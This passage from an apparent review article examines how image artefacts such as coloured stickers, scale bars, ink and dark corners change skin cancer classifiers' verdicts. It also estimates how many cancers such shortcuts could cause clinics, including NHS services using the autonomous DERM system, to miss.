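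The whole 7.0-point difference in the average must come from melanomas, because the artefact appeared only on them and the images of every other type of lesion were identical in both tests. If the average covers eight types of lesion, the detection rate for melanoma fell by 56 points. If it covers nine, the number of classes that Rane and colleagues give, the rate fell by 63 points. Either way, the classifier failed to recognise more than half of the melanomas when the artefact was missing, though it may have labelled some of them as another cancer.

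They used these classifiers to test their own method, ICON, which analyses the inside of the network instead of its verdicts. For a set of labelled images, ICON measures how much of the variation in a layer's output each artefact explains, after allowing for the other artefacts and the diagnosis. At the final output, the planted artefact's share of the total importance rose from about 0% to 43% as the artefact became more common in the training melanomas.

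Rane and colleagues used the classifier that had never seen the artefact as a negative control. They tested it on nine sets of images in which the artefact was increasingly correlated with melanoma, and ICON assigned the artefact less than 1% of the importance in the last two layers every time. A more common method, the *linear probe*, checks whether a simple formula can detect the artefact from a layer's output. It did worse, assigning the artefact up to 12% of the importance, because melanoma and the artefact occurred together in the test images.

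Such false alarms come from assuming that a classifier uses everything it encodes. The early layers of both the affected classifier and the clean one encoded the microscope artefact, simply because it was visible, but the clean classifier filtered it out before producing a classification. An insertion test avoids this mistake because it measures only whether the classification changes, but it can't distinguish a learned response from an accidental one. ICON could help distinguish them if the experimenter has access to the network's inner layers, which a finished product may not allow.

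However, a low ICON score doesn't guarantee a low flip rate. When an artefact and a diagnosis explain the same variation, ICON attributes it to whichever contributes more, so it may attribute some of the artefact's effect to the diagnosis. Rane and colleagues also don't report how often inserting the artefact changed the clean classifier's verdicts. Their result therefore doesn't conflict with Nauta and colleagues' finding that a retrained classifier missed many cancers because of a patch absent from its training images.

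The planted artefact was also associated with malignancy, so a positive control for missed cancers would need an artefact associated with benignity. The experimenter would make versions of the training set with a patch beside 0%, 10%, 20% and so on of the benign lesions, train a classifier on each version, and insert the same kind of patch into images of cancers. The flip rate at 0% would measure the combined effect of an unfamiliar object, covering, pasting and instability. If the flip rate then rose steadily with the share of benign images that had a patch, that would be strong evidence of a learned association.

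## Do other artefacts, approved devices and other kinds of medical image show the same risk?

Other artefacts also change the predictions of other classifiers, including one approved as a medical device. But many published tests either used artefacts that raise the malignancy score or reported only overall accuracy, so they provide little evidence about missed cancers.

### An approved skin cancer classifier

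Moleanalyzer-Pro, the commercial classifier from the Heidelberg poster, is approved as a medical device in Europe. In *Association between different scale bars in dermoscopic images and diagnostic performance* (2021), Winkler, Sies and colleagues tested how it responds to scale bars, the measuring marks in many dermoscopic images. They digitally added six manufacturers' designs, one at a time, to images of 107 moles and 23 melanomas.

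Pewton, Cassidy and colleagues (2024), in *Dermoscopic dark corner artifacts removal*, describe a similar test that Sies and colleagues ran on the same device. The experimenters added small, medium or large dark corners to images of 60 malignant and 173 benign lesions. Dark corners are the black areas that a dermoscope's round lens can leave around the edge of an image. Small and medium ones made little difference. The counts in this table are calculated from the published percentages.

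| Artefact added | Cancers detected | Benign lesions correctly identified |
|---|---|---|
| None (scale bar study) | 20 of 23 (87.0%) | 94 of 107 (87.9%) |
| Scale bars, four worst designs | 20 to 22 of 23 (87.0% to 95.7%) | 0 to 47 of 107 (0% to 43.9%) |
| None (dark corner study) | 54 of 60 (90.0%) | 167 of 173 (96.5%) |
| Large dark corners | 58 of 60 (96.7%) | 152 of 173 (87.9%) |

Sensitivity did not fall with any of the six scale bars or with large dark corners. This is weak reassurance about missed cancers because both artefacts raised malignancy scores, and raising a melanoma's score can't turn a correct verdict into a miss. Surgical ink also raised a commercial classifier's scores in the 2019 study by Winkler, Fink and colleagues. These tests did find false alarms. No published study seems to have taken an artefact known to accompany benign lesions in this device's training data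 and added it to images of cancers.

The number of cancers was also small. The scale bar study reports sensitivity for each design but not how many individual verdicts changed, so flips and reverse flips could have cancelled out. The device missed only three of the 23 melanomas before insertion and never detected fewer than 20 afterwards, so each design caused at most three flips. Even zero flips among 20 detected cancers would be compatible with a true flip rate of about 14%. The six designs don't enlarge the sample, because the same 23 melanomas appear in every set. By the same reasoning, large dark corners caused at most two flips among 54 detected cancers, and zero flips would still allow a true rate of about 5%.

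Comparing the same pairs of images in the opposite order gives a removal test. The device detected 58 cancers with large dark corners and 54 without them, so it detected at least four cancers only when the corners were present. A removal test is meant to find this kind of miss, although the difference here is not statistically significant.

The scale bars also show roughly how strongly an artefact can affect an approved device. With the worst design, the device called all 107 moles malignant. Two designs lowered the AUC from 0.953, one to 0.848 and the other to 0.520, at which the device could barely tell melanomas from moles. If some other artefact lowered the scores as strongly as this bar raised them, the device would miss nearly every cancer beside it. Whether such an artefact exists for this device is unknown.

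Large dark corners, by contrast, left the AUC almost unchanged at 0.962. They raised the scores, but the classifier still ranked cancers above benign lesions about as well as before. A clinic whose images all had large dark corners could reduce false alarms by raising the threshold. But if it then switched to a camera that left no dark corners, it would miss more cancers at that higher threshold.

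An artefact may push a classifier towards malignant even if the classifier never learned to associate the two. Pewton and colleagues trained a research classifier on 5,512 images without dark corners, half of them melanomas, and tested it on 4,124 images with dark corners. Adding artificial dark corners to the training images improved the results, mainly by reducing false alarms. They conclude that the classifier had learned to ignore dark corners instead of treating them as melanoma. But the first version can't have learned to link dark corners with melanoma from its training images, because none had dark corners. An unfamiliar artefact can apparently push scores in either direction, since coloured patches lowered the scores of a classifier that had never seen a patch, while dark corners seem to have raised the scores of this one.

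### Artefacts that push towards benign

The 2022 study by Mikołajczyk and colleagues is more useful here because they counted changes in both directions. The table combines their counts for a classifier trained on real images with the number of images in which they found each artefact by hand. The counts of changes are again averages over five examples of each artefact. Of the 7,530 test images, 1,021 were malignant.

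| Artefact | Found in benign images (per 1,000) | Found in malignant images (per 1,000) | Verdicts changed to benign | Verdicts changed to malignant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black frame | 57 | 251 | 24 | 104 |
| Ruler | 211 | 287 | 76 | 5 |
| Short (shaved) hair | 45 | 51 | 67 | 10 |
| Dense hair | 110 | 50 | 90 | 19 |

Of these four artefacts, only dense hair was clearly more common in benign images, and it changed the most predictions to benign. Those 90 changes equal about 9% of the number of malignant images. This looks like a smaller version of the coloured-patch effect, but the study defines dense hair as hair that covers a significant part of the image. Adding it can hide much of the lesion, which may explain some or all of the changes.

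Like rulers, some other artefacts don't fit a simple account based on associations. Short hair was about equally common in both classes, yet it too mostly changed verdicts to benign. Overall, black frames moved more verdicts towards malignant than towards benign, as expected, but thin frames usually had the opposite effect.

One possible explanation is that a classifier defaults to the more common class when an image is disturbed, and about 86% of cases were benign. The study allows a rough check of this, although its main purpose was to test the effect of adding artificial images to the training data. These images came from *generative adversarial networks* (GANs), pairs of networks in which one learns to produce images that the other can't distinguish from real ones. In one version, adding 15,000 generated malignant images raised the malignant share of the training set from about 14% to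 about 42%. If the classifier had simply been defaulting to the common class, it should then have changed fewer predictions to benign. With rulers, it changed 78, compared with 76 before the generated images were added. A second type of generator reduced the number to 55. Defaulting to the common class is therefore not a convincing explanation for the ruler results, at least on its own.

The generated images also reversed an association by accident. In real images, rulers accompanied malignant lesions more often. In the generated images, they accompanied benign ones more often. Mikołajczyk and colleagues also trained classifiers on generated images alone and tested them on the same real images, with these results for rulers:

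| Training images | Rulers in benign images (per 1,000) | Rulers in malignant images (per 1,000) | Verdicts changed to benign | Verdicts changed to malignant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real | 211 | 287 | 76 | 5 |
| Generated, one generator for both classes | 186 | 110 | 194 | 6 |
| Generated, a separate generator for each class | 94 | 41 | 65 | 90 |

In the second row, changes to benign rose to 194, about 19% of the number of malignant images, as we would expect if the classifier had learned that rulers are a sign of a benign lesion. But rulers were even more strongly associated with benign lesions in the third row, where most changes were to malignant. The results for black frames are just as puzzling. The frames were nearly five times as common in the malignant images from the separate generators as in the benign ones, but inserting them changed 297 verdicts to benign and only 116 to malignant.

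The two classifiers trained only on generated images performed much worse than the one trained on real images, with F1 scores of 80% and 76% compared with 92%, so their predictions may simply have been less stable. Adding images from the separate generators to the real training images did not increase the number of predictions that frames changed. Changes to benign stayed about the same, at 22, and changes to malignant fell from 104 to 37.

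These counts show that several ordinary artefacts can push a classifier towards benign. Among the artefacts tested on the classifier trained on real images, the largest effect was equivalent to about 9% of the malignant images, compared with an overall flip rate of 69.5% for coloured patches. The classifiers and images differ, so the gap can't be attributed to the artefacts alone. One difference is that both classes in the 2022 study included images with the artefact, unlike in the coloured-patch archive.

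### Plasters, ink and reflections in ISIC 2019

In separate work, researchers try to correct what they call "Clever Hans" models, named after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to cues from its questioner. Much of this work uses ISIC 2019, and some of it inserts artefacts to test whether a correction worked.

*Finding and Removing Clever Hans* (2019) explains that adding an artefact is usually easier than removing one because an opaque mark destroys the pixels beneath it, and no program can recover them with certainty. The paper measures the effect of an added artefact by the average size of the change in the classifier's output. Like the mean absolute change in score, this average doesn't show whether the scores rose or fell.

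*A Study of Artifacts on Melanoma Classification under Diffusion-Based Perturbations* (Jin and Ghassemi, 2025) used an image generator to add single artefacts to skin images and compared the results with the originals. It found that classifiers were more sensitive to ink markings, rulers and patches across three collections, ISIC 2018, HAM10000 and PH2. This supports testing patches, but sensitivity in this sense again doesn't measure how many melanomas changed classification to benign.

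Pahde and colleagues pasted plasters (their "band-aids"), skin-marker ink and rulers into ISIC 2019 images. The accuracy of their VGG-16 network fell from 80.1% to 71.5% with plasters, 71.8% with ink and 68.7% with rulers. These averages don't show how many cancers the network reclassified as benign.

Using the artefact labels from Pahde's group, Rane and colleagues counted plasters in only 184 of this collection's 25,331 images (0.7%). In the archive that Nauta and colleagues used, 46% of the benign images had a coloured patch. Pasting in plasters still lowered accuracy by 8.6 percentage points, which suggests that an artefact doesn't have to be common in the training data to affect the classifier, unless much of the loss came from the plasters covering lesions.

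In one of their attempts to correct the network, Pahde and colleagues trained it further while penalising it for relying on the pixels of the plaster. Accuracy on images with plasters rose from 71.5% to 74.4%, and accuracy on the original images fell from 80.1% to 78.0%, so the gap shrank from 8.6 points to 3.6. If the whole loss had come from plasters covering part of the image, teaching the network to ignore them should not have helped, because the covered pixels were still missing. At least part of the effect therefore seems to come from the plasters themselves. The remaining gap could be due to covering, incomplete correction or both.

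They also planted an artificial shortcut by adding a short text to some training images of a single class. When they added the text to every test image, VGG-16's accuracy dropped from 86.9% to 19.1%. Two other networks fell from 89.5% to 35.6% and from 90.8% to 30.2%. A planted artefact can thus almost completely determine a classifier's output. The class isn't named in the main account of the experiment, so we can't tell whether the errors would have been missed cancers or false alarms.

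*Reactive Model Correction* (2024) lists three artefacts in ISIC 2019 that are strongly correlated with diagnoses. Plasters tend to appear with ordinary moles, skin-marker ink with moles and benign keratoses (harmless growths), and bright reflections with benign keratoses. Because all three are associated with benign lesions, any of them might lead a classifier trained on this collection to miss a cancer.

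The ink is the most worrying of the three. It raised the commercial classifier's scores in the 2019 study, but in ISIC 2019 it is associated with benign diagnoses. A classifier trained on that collection could learn the opposite association and give lower scores to lesions that surgeons mark because they suspect cancer. An artefact's effect therefore depends on the training images, and a developer can't assume that an artefact which caused false alarms in one classifier won't make another miss cancers.

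The 2024 paper also compares ways of correcting a model, using a test set in which every image has an artificial reflection. This is an insertion test with an artefact associated with benign lesions, and the images include malignant ones. But overall accuracy on such a set would not show for how many cancers the model's prediction changed to a benign class.

### Chest X-rays

Chest X-rays often show pacemakers, tubes and wires. Cooke, Jung and colleagues (2025) point out in *RoentMod* that such devices can act as a stand-in for disease. They are often easier to recognise than the disease itself and can have a greater effect on a model's predictions. Because these devices accompany illness, adding one to an X-ray should usually raise the score for disease. The risk of missed disease is in sick patients who don't yet have a tube or wire, so a test that removes devices would be more useful than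 one that adds them.

*Visual concept ranking uncovers medical shortcuts used by large multimodal models* reports one sign of this pattern. The researchers searched for visual features that influenced how a model sorted 400 chest X-rays into normal and abnormal. One of the top features was "wiring", which corresponded to images with pacemaker wires and heart-monitor leads. This suggests a shortcut, but the researchers did not add or remove wires in this experiment, so they did not measure how many verdicts depend on it.

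RoentMod is an image editor that adds signs of disease, such as fluid around the lung or a lung mass, to an existing X-ray. Cooke and colleagues used it to test four published models. They took X-rays that radiologists had reported as normal, added signs of one disease at a time, and checked whether the models' scores for other diseases changed.

The scores for other diseases rose in all four models. In Ark+, the model least affected overall, an added lung mass raised the score for every other finding by 20 to 58 percentiles. Cooke and colleagues conclude that the models use one disease as a shortcut for another, raising their estimates for every disease when a patient shows signs of one.

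This is evidence that shortcuts are common in chest X-ray models, but the experiment differs from an artefact insertion test in two ways. A lung mass is part of the patient's disease, so a change in the score for another disease can be medically reasonable. The starting images were also normal, so the experiment could reveal false alarms but not a disease that the model detected before the insertion and missed after it.

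The editing wasn't perfectly selective either. Two readers checked 800 edited images and judged about 93% of them realistic, though they had no real images for comparison. They also found an enlarged heart in 92% of the images to which RoentMod had added fluid in the lungs, and in 35% to 50% of the images for each of the other added conditions. So when a model raised its score for an enlarged heart, the edited image may have actually shown one.

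Rahman and colleagues' study of skin images, which also edits signs of disease, gives another reason for caution. They trained 18 classifiers on randomly shuffled melanoma labels, so there was no real link between image and diagnosis to learn. These classifiers still showed statistically significant responses to the edits. Properly trained classifiers responded about four times as strongly to increased pigmentation, which makes that response more convincing. Without such a comparison, a significant change in score is weak evidence of what a model has learned.

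One result of the RoentMod study does concern missed disease. Cooke and colleagues trained a new model on a mixture of real and edited X-rays to reduce its use of shortcuts. The model largely stopped raising its scores for unrelated diseases, but it showed a slight tendency to score one disease too low when another was present. They attribute this to the edited training images, each of which had only one added disease. In those images, the presence of one disease was a sign that the others were absent, so the training had in effect replaced one shortcut with a weaker one. Such a model might underrate a lung mass in a patient who also has fluid around the lung, though the paper doesn't report how many diseases it would miss for this reason.

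### Ultrasound and pathology slides

Ultrasound images often contain text and calipers, small marks that show where someone has measured a structure. Mikolaj, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Removing confounding information from fetal ultrasound images*, studied how the text and calipers affect a classifier that recognises standard views of the fetal head, abdomen and thigh bone. The problem is similar to the one in cancer classifiers, because both the text and the arrangement of the calipers reveal which part of the body the image shows.

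They trained the classifier on 2,830 images with markings. It correctly classified 97.0% of test images with markings and 85.6% of those without. This comparison exaggerates the effect, because the two groups contained different images and the unmarked ones were of lower quality. Sonographers usually measure the best image they have, so poorer images tend to remain unmarked.

Mikolaj and colleagues then removed the markings from the training images in six ways and retrained the classifier each time. Accuracy on the unmarked images rose to between 91.7% and 93.8%. The best methods closed about 8 points of the 11-point gap, a reasonable estimate of how much of it the markings caused. Even covering the markings with black boxes helped, although the boxes still showed where they had been.

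Removing the markings from the training data made no significant difference to accuracy on 9,056 unmarked images from another country. The original classifier was right for 80.5% of them, and the retrained classifiers for 79.2% to 80.8%. Something other than the markings must explain most of the classifier's difficulty with images from a new source. A classifier can therefore perform poorly in a new hospital for reasons that a test of one artefact would not reveal.

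If a tumour classifier learned to rely on caliper marks, their effect on its output would depend on what clinicians measure. If they mostly measure suspicious masses, calipers would be associated with malignancy, and the classifier might miss a tumour that nobody had measured. If they also measure many harmless cysts, the association could be weak or even reversed.

The same applies to pathology slides, where possible artefacts include ink and stray material from another sample. Pathologists use ink to mark tumours and to mark the edge of healthy tissue, and these two kinds of mark could have opposite effects. Neither the fetal ultrasound study nor the RoentMod study inserted an artefact into images of confirmed cancers, so their results can't be used to calculate a flip rate for tumours.

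### Models that handle both images and text

The concept-ranking study also tested skin images with OpenFlamingo, a family of open models that take images and text and answer in words. The researchers first looked for features that influenced the model's answers, and several corresponded to the blue or purple ink that dermatologists use to mark lesions before a biopsy. They then added purple dots to generated pictures of skin to check whether the ink affected the answers.

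The dots raised the probability of "malignant", as we would expect from an artefact associated with malignancy. They had this effect on both light and dark skin when the prompt contained no example images with diagnoses, but only on dark skin when it did. The researchers suggest that the examples may have contained different amounts of ink for different skin types.

An ordinary classifier has fixed weights, so one insertion test applies to every later use of the same version. With a model that is given examples in its prompt, a hospital could change how strongly an artefact affects the answers just by choosing different examples. If all the benign examples had a coloured sticker and none of the malignant ones did, the model might treat a sticker as a sign that a lesion is benign. Nobody has shown this for stickers, but an insertion test of such a model should use the exact prompt that clinicians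 will use, including the examples.

The study also found that a slightly larger OpenFlamingo model gave "malignant" a lower probability when the background showed a face or a scalp than when it showed plain skin. Faces and scalps are not artefacts, and the site of a lesion can be legitimate evidence, but the paper warns that this tendency could lead to missed diagnoses on certain parts of the body.

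The experiment doesn't fully support that warning. The discussion refers to "identical lesions" on different backgrounds, but according to the methods section, the generated images contained no lesions. The experiment therefore shows that the background changes the model's output when no lesion is present, and a visible melanoma might outweigh that influence. Unlike an insertion test, the method also needs access to a model's internal calculations, so the researchers could not apply it to commercial models available only through an online interface.

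## How many cancers would a classifier with a high flip rate miss in a clinic?

We can't calculate how many cancers a classifier would miss in a clinic from its flip rate alone. The 69.5% flip rate for coloured patches comes from a test in which every cancer had a patch beside it, but in a clinic few or no cancers might have one. The number missed also depends on whether the effect is as large in real photographs and whether a clinician corrects the classifier's mistakes.

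### From a flip rate to a number of cancers

The formula is short:

extra missed cancers = *N* · *q* · Δ

Here *N* is the number of cancers the classifier examines, *q* is the share of cancer images that contain the artefact, and Δ is the fall in sensitivity when the artefact is present. In the experiment by Nauta and colleagues, sensitivity fell from 0.886 to 0.191, so Δ is 0.695. Without patches, the classifier would miss 114 of 1,000 cancers.

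| Share of cancers with a patch | Extra missed cancers per 1,000 | All missed cancers per 1,000 | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 114 | 88.6% |
| 1% | 7 | 121 | 87.9% |
| 10% | 70 | 184 | 81.7% |
| 46% | 320 | 434 | 56.6% |

These figures illustrate the formula and are not predictions about any product. The 46% in the last row is the share of benign images in the training archive that contain a patch. Nobody has observed such a share among cancers.

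Two mistakes are easy to make with this formula. The first is to use the flip rate among detected cancers, 78%, for Δ. This leaves out the cancers the classifier misses anyway, and would give 78 extra missed cancers in the 10% row instead of 70. The second is to use the artefact's share of all images for *q*. In the archive, 41% of all images had a patch, which would give about 286 extra missed cancers per 1,000. The true number for the archive is zero, because none of its cancers had a patch.

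"Extra" means in addition to the cancers missed without the artefact. The developer's measured sensitivity already reflects some of these extra misses for artefacts that appear beside cancers in the test set, such as rulers, but none for coloured patches.

An artefact with a weak effect can cause as many missed cancers as one with a strong effect if it is more common. In the 2022 experiment by Mikołajczyk and colleagues, inserting rulers caused a net shift to benign predictions equal to about 7% of the number of malignant images, and about 29% of real malignant images had a ruler. If all those changes were in cancers, rulers would cause the classifier to miss about 20 of every 1,000 cancers. A coloured patch would have to appear beside about 3% of cancers to cause as many misses.

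### How often would a cancer have the artefact beside it?

No published count seems to exist of coloured stickers beside cancers in ordinary clinics. Public image collections give some idea of how common other artefacts are. The artefact labels from Gómez-Martínez and colleagues give these shares:

| Artefact | ISIC-2019 (19,000 images) | Derm7pt (1,011 images) | PH2 (200 images) |
|---|---|---|---|
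| Hair | 56.8% | 64.8% | 37.5% |
| Gel bubbles | 37.2% | 76.2% | 34.0% |
| Dark corners | 32.7% | 1.7% | 92.0% |

Rulers appear in 20.3% of the ISIC-2019 images and in none of the PH2 images. Dark corners appear in nearly all the PH2 images, which come from one Portuguese hospital, and in almost none of the Derm7pt images, which come from a teaching atlas. These shares vary so much that a value of *q* from one collection is a poor estimate for another. They can't be used directly in the formula, because they cover all images, not just cancers.

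PH2's 200 images also contain no patches. By the rule of three, the true share at that hospital could still be as high as 1.5%. The patches in the ISIC archive probably came from a study of schoolchildren's moles. If so, they may be almost absent from adult clinics, as Creswell and colleagues expected.

A clinic could quickly change how often cancers are photographed with a colour chart or sticker. It might place a chart beside every lesion to make images from different cameras comparable, or use numbered stickers to tell a patient's moles apart. Nauta and colleagues mention the case in which nobody knows the diagnosis when the photograph is taken. Staff then couldn't reserve stickers for harmless moles, so cancers would get them about as often as benign lesions do. If staff used stickers only for lesions that worried them, cancers would get them more often.

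An average over many clinics would hide such a change. Suppose 50 equally large hospitals use a classifier like the one in the experiment, and one of them starts using a sticker for every patient. Across the 50 hospitals, *q* is only 2%, which means about 14 extra missed cancers per 1,000. But all the extra misses are at that one hospital, where the classifier now detects 19% of cancers instead of 89%.

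Rules about which images a classifier may assess can keep some artefacts out. *Real-world post-deployment performance of a novel machine learning-based digital health technology* (Thomas, Hyde and colleagues, 2023) lists the rules for DERM, a skin cancer classifier used in British hospitals. Staff must exclude lesions obscured by hair, tattoos or scars, but the list does not mention stickers, ink or rulers. Trained photographers or healthcare assistants take the pictures with a standard phone and lens, though an audit found a small number of images taken with an unapproved instrument. Standard procedures make images more alike but may not remove artefacts, because if the procedure included a sticker, every image would contain one.

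Automatic checks may also help. According to HealthDay's *AAD* (2026), a suitability check in a study of a related product, DERM+, let through 992 of 1,074 images. The report doesn't cover whether the check would reject an image because of a sticker.

### Would sensitivity fall as far in practice?

The value of 0.695 comes from one classifier, one threshold and one set of digitally inserted patches. Real ink had about five-sixths the effect of digital ink, but nobody has compared real stickers with digitally pasted ones. If real stickers had half the effect, every number of extra missed cancers in the first table would halve.

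Nauta and colleagues left out some cancers because of overlap, which adds more uncertainty. With those cancers included, the overall flip rate could be anywhere from about 51% to 76%. If 10% of cancers have a patch, the classifier would miss about 51 to 76 extra cancers for every 1,000 cancers.

The calculation is the same whether the score falls because of a learned shortcut or an unfamiliar object, so it also applies to the classifier that Nauta and colleagues retrained on images without patches. That classifier has a Δ of 0.327, so it would miss 33 extra cancers per 1,000 if 10% of cancers had patches beside them.

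The retrained classifier also missed more cancers when there was no patch, 161 per 1,000 compared with 114. The two classifiers miss equally many when

114 + 695 · *q* = 161 + 327 · *q*

which gives a *q* of about 13%. If fewer than 13% of cancers had a patch, the original classifier, shortcut and all, would miss fewer cancers in total. This holds only at the shared threshold of 0.4. The retrained classifier had the higher specificity, so a slightly lower threshold might recover some of the lost cancers without more false alarms than the original produced.

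### Does a clinician correct the mistake?

A wrong output harms the patient only if nobody overrules it. If *r* is the share of the extra wrong verdicts that lead to a missed cancer in spite of the clinician, the formula becomes

extra missed cancers after review = *N* · *q* · Δ · *r*

The value of *r* depends on what the clinic uses the classifier for. Some products only advise a specialist. Moleanalyzer-Pro, for example, gives a clinician additional information to help them decide whether to do a biopsy.

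In *Artificial Intelligence and Its Effect on Dermatologists’ Accuracy in Dermoscopic Melanoma Image Classification* (2020), Maron, Utikal and colleagues tested how often dermatologists follow a classifier's bad advice. Twelve dermatologists each judged 100 images, half of them melanomas and half moles, and later judged them again after seeing a classifier's verdict and confidence. Their average sensitivity rose from 59.4% to 74.6%, so the advice helped overall. But when a dermatologist had been right and the classifier was wrong, they switched to the wrong answer in 39% of cases (95% confidence interval 23% to 56%). When a dermatologist had been wrong and the classifier was right, they switched to the right answer in 46%.

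These results allow a rough estimate of *r*. Take 100 melanomas that a classifier labels benign only because of an artefact. On their own, these dermatologists would have recognised about 59 of them, but the wrong advice would have led them to miss 23 of those. They would have missed the other 41 on their own, but correct advice would have led them to catch 19 of those. The artefact therefore accounts for 42 missed melanomas (23 + 19), so *r* is about 0.42, and the estimate of 70 extra missed cancers in the first table falls to about 29.

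The real figure could be higher or lower. The 39% combines wrong "benign" and wrong "malignant" verdicts, and Maron and colleagues don't report them separately. Only 28% of all switches went from malignant to benign. That may reflect caution, but the dermatologists also had fewer chances to switch in that direction, because they had missed more melanomas than the classifier had.

The displayed confidence probably protected the dermatologists from the classifier's errors. It averaged 72% when the classifier was right and only 35% when it was wrong, and the dermatologists switched more often when confidence was high. Confidence may not be low when a shortcut causes the error, since the classifier in the patch experiment was very confident that many of the altered cancers were benign. However, the dermatologists saw only images. In a clinic, they could examine the patient, ask how the lesion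 had changed and ignore a sticker they knew was irrelevant.

A family doctor is less equipped than a dermatologist to overrule a device. *Learnings from the first AI-enabled skin cancer device for primary care* describes DermaSensor, which the US Food and Drug Administration authorised for physicians who are not dermatologists. The device takes optical readings through a probe instead of classifying photographs, so coloured stickers are not a concern. In a trial with 1,005 patients, its sensitivity was 95.5%, compared with 83% for the primary care physicians. Physicians would therefore have some reason to trust a benign result over their own suspicion, though they also consider the patient's history and their own examination. The device's specificity was only 20.7%, so it gives few benign results that could falsely reassure anyone.

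### A system that can discharge patients without a doctor's review

DERM, made by the London company Skin Analytics, can be used without a clinician checking its benign labels. A family doctor refers a patient with a suspicious lesion, staff photograph the lesion through a magnifying lens attached to a smartphone, and DERM labels it. According to NICE's *Artificial intelligence (AI) technologies for assessing and triaging skin lesions* (2025), a benign label takes the patient off the urgent cancer pathway, with advice on what to watch for. A dermatologist reviews the case only if the label is cancer or pre-cancer. For benign labels, *r* is close to 1 unless the patient comes back or has another lesion that DERM flags.

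NICE, the body that assesses treatments for the National Health Service (NHS) in England, recommended DERM in May 2025 for three years of use while the company gathers more evidence. The conditions include regular monitoring and review by a professional for people with black or brown skin. NICE last reviewed the guidance in March 2026 and left the recommendations unchanged. In *NHS England's AI based skin lesion analysis technology*, the health service suggests that hospitals consider starting with a second read by a clinician, then move to autonomous use once they are confident in their local procedures.

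The British Association of Dermatologists recommends that all patients have some input from a dermatologist until there is more evidence, according to The Independent's *New AI tool to spot skin cancer to be used in NHS*.

Use of DERM is growing all the same. Skin Analytics (2026) reports in an October press release that DERM has assessed over 250,000 patients and will go live in all 18 NHS trusts in South East England from autumn 2026. In June, the company announced DERM Zero, which makes autonomous decisions from ordinary smartphone photographs, for example in pharmacies. These photographs are taken without the magnifying lens, so they will probably show more of the surroundings, including more plasters, pen marks and other artefacts.

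Several estimates of DERM's sensitivity exist. Walton, Llewellyn and colleagues (2026) pooled the published studies in an independent review, *Artificial Intelligence technologies for assessing skin lesions for referral*. The last column of the table is calculated.

| Evidence | Sensitivity | Missed per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Pooled studies, all skin cancers (Walton and colleagues) | 96.1% | 39 |
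| Company data from NHS services, all skin cancers (NICE) | 97% | 30 |
| Company data from NHS services, melanoma (NICE) | 95% | 50 |
| DERM+, 126 biopsied melanomas (HealthDay) | 93.7% | 63 |
| Company's monitoring after launch, all skin cancers (Skin Analytics) | 98% | 20 |

Dermatologists miss cancers too. In one study that NICE cites, DERM detected 96.0% of cancers and dermatologists who saw the patients in person detected 93.8%. In another, DERM detected 94.0% and dermatologists working from images detected 97.0%. The confidence intervals overlapped in both studies.

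Skin Analytics also claims that DERM "correctly rules out skin cancer 99.5% of the time". This appears to be the share of benign verdicts that are correct, which is high partly because cancer is rare among these patients (6% of urgent referrals, according to NICE). At that rate, and with the pooled sensitivity and specificity (65.4%) from Walton and colleagues, 99.6% of benign verdicts would be correct. A serious artefact problem would barely change this figure. If an artefact lowered sensitivity by 10 percentage points, the classifier would miss 139 of every 1,000 cancers instead of 39, but the share of benign verdicts that are correct would fall only to 98.7%.

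Thomas and colleagues, several of whom work for Skin Analytics, give the most detailed counts. At two hospitals in 2021 and 2022, a dermatologist working with the company checked every case that DERM had marked for discharge. With an earlier version of DERM, these second readers sent 583 of 1,561 such cases on to a hospital dermatologist, and 12 of the 583 were cancers. With a later version, they sent on 734 of 1,783, and none was cancer. So the readers did not simply defer to a benign verdict, unlike some of the dermatologists in the 2020 experiment, but their only task was to look for missed cancers.

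The later version referred all 248 confirmed cancers. This result includes the effect of any artefacts in the photographs, so the formula can be used in reverse to estimate how common a harmful artefact could have been. By the rule of three, zero misses among 248 cancers means a true miss rate of at most about 1.2%. An artefact with as large an effect as the coloured patch could therefore have been present in no more than about 1.7% of those cancers. This limit doesn't show how DERM would respond if such an artefact became common, and there seems to be no published insertion test of DERM.

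Even the limit of 1.7% is based on the assumption that the hospitals found every cancer. If both DERM and the second reader mistook a cancer for a benign lesion, nobody would have known unless the patient returned. No such patient had returned by the time of the report, but some cancers grow slowly. Anderson, Lo and Guitera (2024) criticised the study, *Real-world post-deployment performance*, in a commentary. In *Response*, the DERM team accepted that the criticism was partly right about attrition bias, the distortion caused by cases dropping out of the count, but argued that this did not substantially undermine the results.

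*HealthDay's EADV (2026)* reports newer data on 8,391 patients at two hospitals, in a pathway where nobody checked the classifier's benign verdicts. One hospital discharged 31% of its patients on the classifier's verdict alone, and the other discharged 25%. The report describes false negatives as "rare" but gives no number, and missed cancers are harder to find without a second reader.

NICE cites an estimate that if DERM alone detects 95% of cancers, a professional's review could raise this to around 98%, which cuts the missed cancers from 50 to 20 per 1,000. The reviewer would then catch 30 of the 50 cancers DERM missed, leaving an *r* of 0.4. This is close to the 0.42 from the experiment with advice, but the agreement may well be chance. Cancers that DERM misses today are probably hard for people too, whereas an artefact could also hide textbook melanomas, and a reviewer should catch more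 of those.

Skin Analytics' *Deploying DERM in NHS Secondary Care* estimates that a hospital trust with 10,000 urgent referrals a year would save the equivalent of about 900 dermatologist appointments by doing without the review. The company has a commercial interest in that argument, but appointments are scarce, and delays can also harm patients.

### Potentially fatal, or hardly ever?

Nauta and colleagues warn that using a classifier with such a shortcut in the clinic could lead to missed treatment and "potentially fatal outcomes". A sceptic can reply that they tested a combination that may hardly ever occur, a melanoma beside a sticker from a study of children. Both sides can accept the fall of 0.695 and still disagree about *q* and *r*.

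A clinic would miss cancers this way only if it used a classifier with this weakness and stickers like those in the training images appeared beside cancers. Real stickers would also have to lower the classifier's scores about as much as stickers pasted into images do, and the clinician would have to be absent or accept its result. These conditions are all plausible, but there is no public evidence that they have all been met anywhere.

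The sceptic's argument holds only if stickers stay rare when a hospital changes its procedures or a company sells the classifier for use in new places. It also requires that no common artefact has a similar effect, which is hard to rule out for a product that nobody has tested with artefacts associated with benign cases.

In a hospital with 10,000 urgent referrals a year, about 600 of them cancers, a classifier like the one in the experiment would detect about ten cancers a week. If every patient had a sticker, it would detect about two, and staff would probably notice the drop. If only 1% of the cancers had a sticker, the hospital would miss about four more cancers a year than it would without stickers, too few to stand out from normal variation.

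## What should developers, regulators and clinics do with the result?

In response to a flip rate, a developer might retrain the classifier, a regulator might ask for more evidence, and a clinic might change how its staff take photographs. All three need a test report detailed enough to act on, and evidence that the chosen remedy reduces missed cancers.

### What a test report should contain

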